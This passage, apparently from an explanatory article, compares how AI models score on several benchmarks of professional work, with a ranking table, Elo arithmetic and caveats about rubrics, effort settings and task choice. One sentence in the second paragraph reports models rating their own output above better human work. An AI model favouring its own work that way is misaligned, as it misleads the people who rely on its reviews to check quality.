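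The second round, in November, included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In hand grading, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. When analysing a data centre, two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects from a contractor.

In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to reduce checking by having the agent review its own work.

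These faults would be hard to capture in a rubric like MKA's, where most criteria have a definite answer. A criterion can require a total area between 61 and 63 square metres, but it is much harder to write one that requires the agent to notice which of its results is interesting. Hong and colleagues found in October that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. MKA's rubrics may therefore favour the kind of work that agents already do best.

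Epoch's trial is limited too, because eleven tasks from one research institute are a small sample and a model's single attempt can go unusually well or badly. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will always fail most of those left. No model met the standard on any of the remaining tasks, but that doesn't mean AI can't do any of Epoch's work.

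### Do the tests agree on the best model?

Several of the same models appear in more than one of these tests.

| Model | MKA, Climb-WSR | AA-Briefcase, Elo | Remote Labor Index | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57% | 1781 | 41.3% | 82% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 56% | 1697 | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54% | Below the top 15 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53% | 1796 | About 21% | – |
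| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | Below the top 15 | About 21% | 65% (October) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | Below the top 15 | – | 65% |

AA-Briefcase is part of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, so models that have an index score but aren't in AA-Briefcase's top 15 presumably rated below the 15th entry's 1653.

Fable 5.2 does well everywhere. It comes first in three of the four columns, and in AA-Briefcase it is only 30 points behind Sonnet 5.5. For two models whose ratings differ by *d* points, the higher-rated one should win a share of the comparisons equal to:

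1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d* ÷ 400))

A model with a 30-point lead wins about 54% of the time. The tests agree despite using such different tasks and graders, so Fable 5.2's high place on MKA is unlikely to be an artifact of the rubrics.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes and reserves it for difficult, complex or long tasks. His view would help explain why the two models are close on MKA and far apart on freelance projects. It fits AA-Briefcase less well, since Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead there, though within the margin of error.

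The Gemini models' standing changes the most between MKA and AA-Briefcase. Carbon is one point ahead of Opus 5.5 on MKA but at least 143 points behind it on AA-Briefcase, so Opus 5.5 should win about 70% of their comparisons there. AA-Briefcase relies more on business records and less on drawings and scans, so the most likely explanation is that Carbon is better at reading pictures than at long analytical work. Its first place on VIALS-AA also suggests this. Google's role in building MKA could also have given Carbon an advantage on it, which would produce a similar pattern.

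A model's score also depends on its effort setting. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5.2 drops from 1781 at maximum effort to 1676 at high effort, and that 105-point drop is larger than its 84-point lead over Neon. An employer who picks the top-ranked model and then runs it at a cheaper setting may get the performance of a model several places lower.

A model's ranking can depend heavily on which work is tested. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, finished 17 points behind Fable 5.2 in Epoch's trial but leads GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). Kan and colleagues also call Fable 5.2 smart but expensive, and Neon a big improvement that is still overrated. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. The test is very hard, and the best model scored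 just 12% when it came out in early November, according to *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026).

For GDPx, SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects companies to earn the most from advanced AI, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. MKA has tasks from all three. An insurer would learn more from MKA than from GDPx about how well models handle the kind of files its staff use, but it would still need to test the models on its own claims and measure how long its staff take to correct the results.
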